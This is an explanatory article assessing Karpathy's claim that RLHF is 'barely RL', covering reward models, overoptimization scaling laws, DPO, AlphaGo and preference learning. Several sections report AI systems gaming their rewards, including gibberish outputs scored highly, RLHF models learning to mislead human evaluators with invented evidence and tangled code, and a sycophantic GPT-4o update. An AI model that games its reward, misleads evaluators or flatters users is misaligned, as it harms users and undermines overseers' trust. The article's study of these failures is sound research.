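# Karpathy's claim that RLHF is "just barely RL"

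## What did Karpathy claim about RLHF?

On August 7, 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in a post on X, *RLHF is just barely RL*, that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) barely counts as reinforcement learning. RLHF is a standard last step in training chatbots such as ChatGPT. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

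Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by letting it act and making the actions that earn more reward more likely. The reward can be based on a fact, such as whether the model won a game. In RLHF, it is the output of a second neural network, the reward model, which engineers have trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Karpathy wrote, "RL is powerful. RLHF is not," objecting to the use of this prediction in place of a factual reward.

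### Training a chatbot in 2024

Karpathy describes RLHF as the last of three stages in training a language model. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on 300 billion tokens, according to Karpathy's talk *State of GPT* (2023). Pretraining produces a model that continues documents. The online textbook *RLHF Book* illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush's name and then keeps going, mentioning the governor of Florida, calendar trivia and John McCain. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has also gone through RLHF and other later training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

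In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to answer by imitating them. In the RLHF stage, people compare answers instead of writing them.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the recipe that became standard and used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, and the supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts with written answers. For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this produced several hundred thousand comparisons. The reward model learned to predict which response in each pair the contractors preferred. The team then trained the language model with an RL algorithm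 called proximal policy optimization. In RL, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. No human looks at the responses during this last stage.

### The mathematics of RLHF

A reward model r takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. What gives the number a meaning is a rule for turning two scores into a probability. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

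P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(a) and r(b) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The rule is a form of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to infer competitors' strengths from paired contests. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied it to people's choices between short video clips of a program's behavior.

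Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the reward model scores answer a at 1.5 and answer b at 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will choose a over b. If the labeler chooses a, the training loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler chooses b, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training makes a larger adjustment, raising b's score and lowering a's. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters, so scores have no natural zero and no particular score means that an answer is correct.

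The RL step then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that the policy π generates for it, and E is the average over many such prompts and responses. π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy from before RL began. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the responses π generates, where π(y|x) is the probability that π assigns to response y after prompt x. It is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly the expression penalizes moving away from π₀.

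Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, which makes the penalty fairly small. A response that the policy has made 100 times as likely as it was at the start incurs a penalty of 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09 points, which a small gain in score can offset. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to the sort that the reward model saw in training. The second effect guards against the failure Karpathy describes, but he does not mention the penalty in his post.

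### The argument of the post

Karpathy argues from the example of Go, the board game at which DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed the best human players after training on whether it won its games. His argument has seven steps.

1. RLHF would have made a poor AlphaGo. To train a Go program this way, one would show people two board positions, ask which they like better, collect "say 100,000 comparisons", fit a reward model to them, and have the program learn moves that lead to high-scoring positions. Karpathy thinks it obvious that this would have gone nowhere interesting. It is a thought experiment, and he cites no attempt to run it.

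2. The reward model is a "vibe check", and vibes can mislead. A position can look strong to a human and still lose. In the same way, a chatbot's reward model gives high scores to the kinds of answers that raters tend to like, whether or not those answers solve the problem. This fault would remain even if the network copied its raters perfectly.

3. The policy finds adversarial examples, meaning inputs to which the network gives a badly wrong score. Karpathy considers this "much worse" than a misleading vibe. A reward model has billions of parameters and has seen only a sliver of the possible responses, so some nonsense will score very well by chance. RL makes high-scoring responses more likely without regard to why they scored high. Karpathy's illustration is a chatbot that starts to answer many prompts with "The the the the the the".

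4. Patching does not cure this. Engineers can add the offending responses to the reward model's training data with low scores, but then "you'll find other adversarial examples next time around".

5. So RLHF has to stop early. Karpathy puts the limit at a few hundred or a few thousand optimization steps, after which the policy begins to game the reward model.

6. Nobody had yet done better with language models. As of August 2024, Karpathy wrote, no "production-grade *actual* RL" on a language model had been "convincingly achieved and demonstrated in an open domain, at scale". He blames the difficulty of getting actual rewards. In Go the reward is "cheap to evaluate and impossible to game", but he asks what the objective reward would be for summarizing an article, answering a vague question about a software installation, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python.

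7. Whoever solves that problem will be able to run the kind of RL that produced AlphaGo, and the resulting model would have "a real shot of beating humans in open-domain problem solving". Karpathy attaches no date to this. He says only that the problem is not impossible in principle, and that it will take some creative thinking.

Karpathy's argument depends mostly on adversarial examples and on the claim that patching cannot keep up with them. If misleading vibes were the only problem, a policy would improve until it matched its raters' taste and then level off, and further training would do neither good nor harm. Better raters would also help, since a Go master's preferences between positions are more reliable than a beginner's. But even flawless raters would not remove adversarial examples, because the errors lie in the network, in regions where no rater supplied a comparison.

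The InstructGPT results give some support to this picture. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose choices were not used in training, the models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. On ordinary responses, then, a reward model predicts one labeler's choice nearly as well as another labeler would, but Karpathy worries about what happens once RL has moved the policy away from ordinary responses.

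He offers no training log for his "The the the" example, but others have reported similar cases. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes early runs in which the policy earned inflated rewards with empty lines, random characters and unfinished words. The researchers got training under control by rescaling the reward, but this made learning slow. This one small project shows that the failure happens, but not how often or whether it always returns.

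Karpathy's claim about patching is his least supported. He states it from experience and gives no argument that the supply of adversarial examples is endless in practice. A version of patching was already part of the standard recipe. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can keep collecting comparisons on the newest policy, train a new reward model on them and repeat, although most of their own comparisons came from models that had not yet been through RL. Karpathy's estimate of the step limit does fit their training run, which used 256,000 responses in batches of 512, or 500 steps, though they do not say that they stopped there because the policy had begun to game the reward model.

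Karpathy's wording matters for judging what he predicted. He wrote of "actual rewards" and "actual RL". His post does not mention reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the now common term for training on rewards that a program can check. According to the *RLHF Book*, researchers coined that term only that fall. An actual reward is the thing one wants, such as a won game or a funny joke, whereas a verifiable reward is something a program can confirm, such as a passing test, and code can pass its tests and still be wrong.

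### What Karpathy concedes

The post is less critical of RLHF than its title suggests. Karpathy explains at length why RLHF is "a net helpful step" in building an assistant, though he says he is "a bit surprised" that it works at all. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* leaves out that explanation and reports that he sees the method as a bottleneck and a stopgap, words he did not use.

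His favorite explanation is what he calls the generator-discriminator gap. For many tasks, picking the best of several answers is much easier than writing a good one. An average labeler asked for a poem about paperclips will probably write a poor one, but can pick out a decent poem from a handful. Karpathy had made the same point in his 2023 talk, using a haiku as the example. Supervised fine-tuning can only imitate what labelers write, while RLHF uses their comparisons. Because labelers judge answers better than they write them, RLHF can steer a policy toward answers that none of them could have produced.

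The summarization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and had labelers compare the output with summaries written by the original posters. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times its size, which had only imitated human summaries, 43% of the time. Some of the advantage came from length, since the models trained with feedback wrote longer summaries, but after a correction for length labelers still preferred those of a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model about 65% of the time. The experiment is not a clean test of the gap, because the writers and judges differed in more than their task. The writers were Reddit users who quickly wrote a line or two, while the judges were paid, trained and supervised.

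InstructGPT gives a more direct measure of what RLHF adds to supervised fine-tuning. Labelers preferred its responses to those of the purely supervised model about 73% of the time. But the reward model is trained to predict labelers' preferences, so this result mostly confirms that RLHF produces answers that look better to people. Karpathy never disputed that, but he doubts whether the answers that look better will still be better as training continues.

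He also allows that RLHF can reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts. If the reward model is good enough to detect an invention, it can give that response a low score, and the policy learns to avoid risky assertions when it is unsure. The mechanism depends heavily on that condition, but Karpathy drops the subject after a sentence or two as too large for the post. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its responses on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, against 41% for GPT-3. GPT-3 had been through neither supervised fine-tuning nor RLHF, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Those tasks also favor Karpathy's mechanism, because a labeler can check the response against the prompt. When the model produces a claim from memory, the labeler may have nothing to check it against and can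 prefer a confident invention.

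## Does a model trained against a learned reward end up gaming it?

In most experiments, a model trained against a learned reward ends up gaming it if training runs long enough, though the point at which this happens varies widely. Karpathy's argument describes two problems that need separate tests. People can mistakenly approve wrong answers, and the reward model can misjudge unfamiliar responses.

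Researchers call it overoptimization when training keeps improving a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, after the true objective has stopped improving or started to get worse.

### Measuring the reward model's errors

Observing overoptimization requires knowing the true reward as well as the reward model's score, and paying people to judge a policy at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they trained a policy against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.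 Because the gold model is right by definition, it cannot approve a response by mistake, and any fall in its score comes from the proxy's errors.

As training went on, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score under RL with the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the one it started from, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant α sets how fast true reward improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. (This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in the RLHF objective.) With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the formula gives:

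| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 (the peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

At a KL of about 148, the policy is no better than before training, though its proxy score is at its highest. True reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a modest change in β moves the peak a long way. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 shifts it from a KL of 20 to about 106 and raises the best true reward from 1.8 to 3.1. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as they made the proxy larger, while α hardly changed. Larger policies peaked at about the same KL, though they tried only two sizes.

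Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy producing responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, which is also Karpathy's explanation. Random noise in the proxy would not explain it. If the proxy score were the gold score plus well-behaved noise, the policy's gold score would still rise, though by less than its proxy score. Karpathy's "The the the" is an extreme case, and the responses need not be gibberish. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup.

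The experiment's main weakness is that it uses a gold model in place of people. The gold model and the proxies are all GPT-3 networks and may share errors that a person would not make. If they do, the simulation understates the problem.

### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but they could not fit a clean law to the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

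√min(log M, K).

Suppose the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve. The best of n random responses then beats the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations, so each extra candidate adds less than the one before. A policy with a KL budget of K can do about as well as the best of e^K candidates. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this simple model they carry no information about any others. The gain stops growing once the policy has used up either its KL budget or the information in the comparisons.

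Collecting more comparisons is therefore a weak remedy. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising the KL budget by only log 10, or about 2.3. When the number of comparisons, M, is what limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, raises the theoretical ceiling by about 40%.

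The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, whereas a real reward model generalizes between similar responses, so the test matters more than the proof. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square-root law explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward reached, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a law in which reward grows in proportion to M. The best true reward clearly grows very slowly, but the evidence for the exact square root is weaker and comes mostly from the larger proxies. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training a new one, and they used no human labels.

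The theorem assumes that the designers choose all the comparisons before seeing any labels. It is therefore an argument against collecting more of the same data, but it doesn't show whether labeling the newest policy's responses would work better.

### Do the remedies work?

The patching that Karpathy dismisses consists of labeling the newest policy's responses and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict its effect. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, true reward is higher by β · d · log k than with a single reward model. With the constants in the table and four rounds, the policy at d = 12.2 would score about 6.8 instead of zero, and the peak would move from d = 4.5 to about d = 18. The prediction assumes that every new reward model is as useful as the first, and Gao and colleagues expected it to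 fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in a similar simulation, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and even smaller proxy reward models. Each round added labels for responses to 1,000 prompts. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, and true reward rose most when they trained each reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far. For most methods the gains tapered off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four under every design they tried. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from overoptimization in that round, so restarting from the original policy was safer, though it limited how far optimization could go. The models were tiny and four rounds is not many, but the result supports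 Karpathy's claim that new errors turn up after each patch. It also shows that the patches allow a good deal of useful training in the meantime.

Designers can also train an ensemble of several reward models and use their average score, or the lowest score that any of them gives. A response that exploits a quirk of one model may not score well on the rest. But models trained on similar comparisons can share errors, such as scoring long responses too highly. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can help. They cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, who write in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward hacking means earning a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Wolf and colleagues tried ensembles of the reward models from successive rounds, and some overoptimization remained with these too.

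The KL penalty, a standard part of RLHF, acted like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments. When they varied its strength, policies at the same KL had the same gold score, whether the penalty had kept them there or training had stopped there. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty can still be a convenient way to choose the stopping point. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that the first project to apply RLHF to language models picked a target KL and adjusted the penalty automatically to stay near it.

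Designers can also do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, making each preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO still overoptimizes, even though the policy never generates responses for a reward model to score and so can't learn to exploit that model's errors. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Quality rose and then fell as KL grew. With loose limits on KL, models often did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the comparisons. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RL described these curves well, although a quadratic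 in d did about equally well.

This complicates Karpathy's account, in which RL does the damage by searching out adversarial examples. Rafailov and colleagues caution that the causes may differ between the two kinds of training, but a limited set of comparisons seems to be enough to cause overoptimization even without that search. Length was not the whole problem, because the models still overoptimized after the researchers added a correction for it. Larger models were less prone to the decline. This need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters, because in DPO one network serves as both policy and implicit reward model, so enlarging it enlarges both.

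### Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh" example

None of these experiments shows a policy discovering the kind of nonsense that Karpathy describes. His best example came a year after the post, in October 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* about training a model to solve math problems with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score another model's output. The reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score, but the model's solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had not been trained on such strings and gave them full marks.

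Karpathy said that adversarial examples are "almost guaranteed" when a language model assigns the reward. He thought such training might work for "maybe 10 steps or 20 steps", but not for 100 or 1,000. He gave no details of the models or the run, so his story shows that the failure can occur, but not how often. He made a more cautious claim about patching than in 2024. He still believed that after the judge is taught that "dhdhdhdh" deserves zero, there would be "an infinity" of other examples, but he thought they would probably become harder to find after a few rounds, though he was not sure. The simulations by Wolf and colleagues fit this later view better than his original post.

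### When people approve of wrong answers

Anyone can see that output like "dhdhdhdh" is wrong. Approval given by mistake is harder to catch because the people checking the model make the same mistake as the people whose judgments trained it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with human evaluators on two tasks that have known answers, sampling 250 questions for each. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, all experienced readers, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

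They trained the reading model against two reward models, one fitted to judgments of similar arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. Instead, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The last two columns below give the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

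| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three models. The reading models invented or cherry-picked evidence more convincingly, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than RL itself.

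The reading results have a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the policy saw only the start of each passage. In about 86 to 88% of cases, that was too little to determine the answer. The reward models saw none of the passage. Under these conditions, the policy could learn to sound convincing but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of reward hacking. They repeated only the version with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human study. When they cut the passages short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking did not return,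 so the missing text alone cannot explain the original reward hacking.

In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team defended the setup as realistic, arguing that people short of time cannot check a long document either. That fairly describes some labeling work, but the 2024 paper presented the result as a product of standard RLHF and did not mention the missing text. The reading experiment is best taken as evidence about judges who cannot check an answer. The programming result is somewhat more reliable, although the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

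OpenAI met the same failure in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made the model markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

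Before the release, automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. An adversarial example cannot explain this episode, because real people gave the approval. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. Users rating their own conversations may also be easier to please than paid labelers following instructions. But the case shows that approval from real users can rise while the model gets worse by its maker's own standard.

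### How many steps?

The evidence supports Karpathy's premises that human approval is an imperfect proxy and that optimizing a fixed reward model eventually lowers true quality. There is less support for the idea that this failure usually produces nonsense, and he offers mainly anecdotes for it. His limit of "a few hundred/thousand steps" is too general, and his own later figure for LLM judges is at least ten times lower.

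Steps are a poor unit for such a limit. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grows in proportion to the steps. Under their formula, a run whose true reward peaks at step 500 would be back where it started by about step 1,360. But a lower learning rate would increase both step counts, and a larger reward model would move the peak to a higher d. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 steps in each round with a very low learning rate, and true reward still improved over successive rounds. To know when to stop, a team has to keep measuring true quality during training, using judgments that don't come from the reward model.

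## Is RLHF really reinforcement learning?

By the textbook definition, RLHF is reinforcement learning, though an unusually simple case of it. Karpathy overstates his point when he concludes in *RLHF is just barely RL* that RLHF is useful "but it's not RL". He puts it better earlier in the post: "This is not RL like AlphaGo was." AlphaGo kept getting better at winning as it trained, but he doubts that a chatbot trained on a reward model keeps getting better at its real task.

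### The textbook definition

RL requires a policy that acts and learns from reward, but nothing in the definition says where the reward must come from. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the *RLHF Book*, gives the update rule behind the algorithms that made RLHF popular:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here Δθ is the change to the policy's parameters, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change that raises the probability of action a in situation s. Ψ measures how well the action turned out. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely, and a negative Ψ makes it less likely.

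AlphaGo's RL stage used the same rule. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) set Ψ to +1 for every move in a game the program won and −1 for every move in a game it lost. In RLHF, Ψ usually measures how far a response's score is above or below average. If a response scores 1.5 and the policy's average response to that prompt scores 0.5, Ψ is +1, and the update makes the response more likely, as it did for moves in games AlphaGo won.

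Imitation fits the same formula, with Ψ fixed at 1 and a human choosing the actions. In RL, the policy tries its own actions and the reward determines which ones to reinforce. The standard RLHF recipe works this way, but DPO, which people often call RLHF, does not. Lambert's *Beyond "Just Style"*, for example, labels the output of a model trained with DPO "post-RLHF". So some methods called RLHF are not RL, but for a different reason from Karpathy's.

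### One prompt, one response, one score

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves. Each move changes the board, as does the opponent's reply, and the reward arrives only at the end, so training has to assign credit among the moves. In ordinary RLHF, the policy receives a prompt, writes a response and gets one score, and the next prompt is unrelated to the last. Lambert notes that many implementations treat the whole response as a single action. RL researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. One can also treat each token as an action, but then only the policy's own text changes between actions.

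This simplicity is a fair reason to call RLHF "barely" RL, but Karpathy's objection is to learned rewards, which is a separate issue. A policy that answers a math problem and gets its reward from an answer key faces the same one-step problem, yet his objection would not apply to it. An agent in a video game can face thousands of connected decisions while a reward model supplies all its rewards.

### How AlphaGo learned

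Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's policy network to imitate human experts, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, until it could predict an expert's move 57% of the time. They then had it play against earlier versions of itself, with the game's result as the only reward. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated people.

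AlphaGo also had a value network, which predicted who would win from a given position. Its training data was 30 million positions, each taken from a different game of self-play and labeled with that game's winner. That is 300 times as many labels as the 100,000 comparisons in Karpathy's thought experiment. During play, AlphaGo looked ahead and judged future positions both by the value network's prediction and by quickly playing the game out to see who won. Giving the two equal weight worked best, winning at least 95% of games against versions that used only one.

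Karpathy's description of AlphaGo as "actual RL" omits its reliance on imitation. When the program searched for moves, suggestions from a network trained to imitate human players worked better than those from the stronger RL policy. Silver and colleagues presume this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves. RL contributed mainly through the value network.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, fits Karpathy's description better. It dropped the human games, hand-designed inputs, two separate networks and quick playouts that AlphaGo had used (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). It started from random play. Before each move, it ran a search guided by its network, and training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choice of move and the winner of the game. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had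 defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. In Go, a closer match to human choices did not mean stronger play. Silver and Richard Sutton have since argued that the next wave of AI cannot just copy human language or judgments. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* likens their position to Karpathy's.

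Both programs relied on learned evaluations, as RLHF does. Search favors positions the network rates highly, including any it overrates, so in principle it could exploit the network's errors. In AlphaGo Zero, game results corrected those errors. Suppose the network rates a position at 0.9, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and the program then loses. The squared error is (−1 − 0.9)², or 3.61, compared with 0.01 if it had won, and training pushes the rating down. In RLHF, nothing lowers an overrated response's score until engineers retrain the reward model on new comparisons.

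### Human comparisons in video games

Seven years before Karpathy's post, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind tried something close to his thought experiment in simpler games than Go. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, they trained agents on human comparisons, without showing them the game's score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent was training, and the contractors kept receiving new clips of the agent's behavior. The team thanked Karpathy, among others, for reading drafts of the paper.

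In eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched RL on the true reward. The team used 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, with mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, the agent outscored one that the same algorithm had trained on the game's real score, because contractors gave it credit for getting closer to other cars before it could pass them. In Q*bert, it failed to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The team also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function.

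The results were much worse when the team collected all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless, repetitive volleys. The labels in this test came from the game's true score, so human mistakes cannot explain the failure. The reward model, trained only on early behavior, had learned just part of the true reward, and the agent maximized that part.

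Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) examined this failure more closely in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They froze reward models that had already guided agents successfully and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the true score collapsed. When the reward model kept receiving new comparisons during training, the researchers saw only temporary exploits. Labelers could mark down an exploit once it became common in the agent's play.

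Fresh comparisons did not correct the labelers' bad judgment, however. The human labelers in this study tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant to encourage exploration, but the resulting rewards left agents stuck in repetitive, fruitless behavior. Agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than those trained on simulated labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

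### Would it have worked in Go?

Experiments on Atari games cast some doubt on Karpathy's claim that RLHF would "clearly" have led nowhere interesting in Go. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro with a few thousand comparisons and some human demonstrations, although most of their runs used simulated labels and the human expert in Enduro was not very good. A Go program trained on 100,000 comparisons would probably have learned something.

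A Go program trained with RLHF probably would not have beaten Lee Sedol, but human misjudgment may have been a bigger obstacle than the adversarial examples Karpathy stresses. In Atari, new human comparisons largely stopped the program from exploiting the reward model, but the labelers' misjudgments remained. These would be more serious in Go, because anyone can see a point scored in a two-second clip of Pong, while two Go positions may differ in a detail that decides the game a hundred moves later. Stronger players would give better labels, and search could make the program somewhat stronger than they are, but it could not learn from the labels that a position all the labelers liked was in fact lost.

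The answer also depends on which positions people compare. If they saw only finished games, anyone who could count territory would pick the winner, and the reward model would only have to learn the scoring rule. The comparisons would then carry the same information as AlphaGo's reward. So RLHF would fail in Go because people judge unfinished games by feel, not simply because the reward comes from people.

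The Atari results also may not apply to chatbots. There are far more possible responses to a prompt than situations in Pong, so a labeler is less likely to come across each new exploit. The language-model simulations by Wolf and colleagues are closer to a chatbot's situation, and their results are less encouraging, since some overoptimization remained after four rounds of new labels.

### When preference is the goal

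A game of Go has a winner regardless of what spectators think, so a reward model trained on human preferences would be a substitute for the real goal. A joke has no comparable result and succeeds if people find it funny, so for tone and style such a model approximates the real goal.

Lambert defends RLHF against early critics who dismissed it as "just style transfer". He replies that style is "a never-ending source of human value" and hard to separate from content. Meta's Llama 3 chat models, for example, ranked very high on Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. He attributes this to their personality, which was more succinct and clever than that of other models at the time. He argues that RLHF would be worth having even if it only made models more fun to use.

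Karpathy's best answer is that a policy can still exploit the reward model's errors, even when preference is the right target. A person's quick choice between two answers can also differ from what they would want on reflection. Lambert's own account contains evidence of this. Preference training often brings large gains on tests in which a language model picks the better answer, without comparable gains on Arena. Longer answers can seem more thorough to someone judging quickly. Alibaba found that DPO improved its early Qwen models' human preference ratings but lowered their benchmark scores.

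RLHF doesn't always cause these problems. Lambert's example of RLHF done well is Starling Beta, a 2024 model that rose ten places on Arena after training with a reward model. Its answers also grew longer, but in a way that users found helpful. His defense is strongest for tone and humor, which are matters of taste. Helpfulness depends on both taste and fact. For example, instructions for installing software should be pleasant to read, but they also have to work, and a rater who doesn't try them can judge only how pleasant they are to read.

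### What people are asked to reward

An earlier answer in the LessWrong forum thread *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment* also criticizes human ratings, but it argues that RLHF is "just a fancy word for reinforcement learning", with no principled difference between the two. (Outer alignment is the problem of specifying a reward that captures what the designers want.) On this view, RLHF inherits this long-standing problem from RL, because the term "RLHF" barely specifies what the model is rewarded for. Its complaint is that RLHF in practice means hiring people to think about each task for a few seconds.

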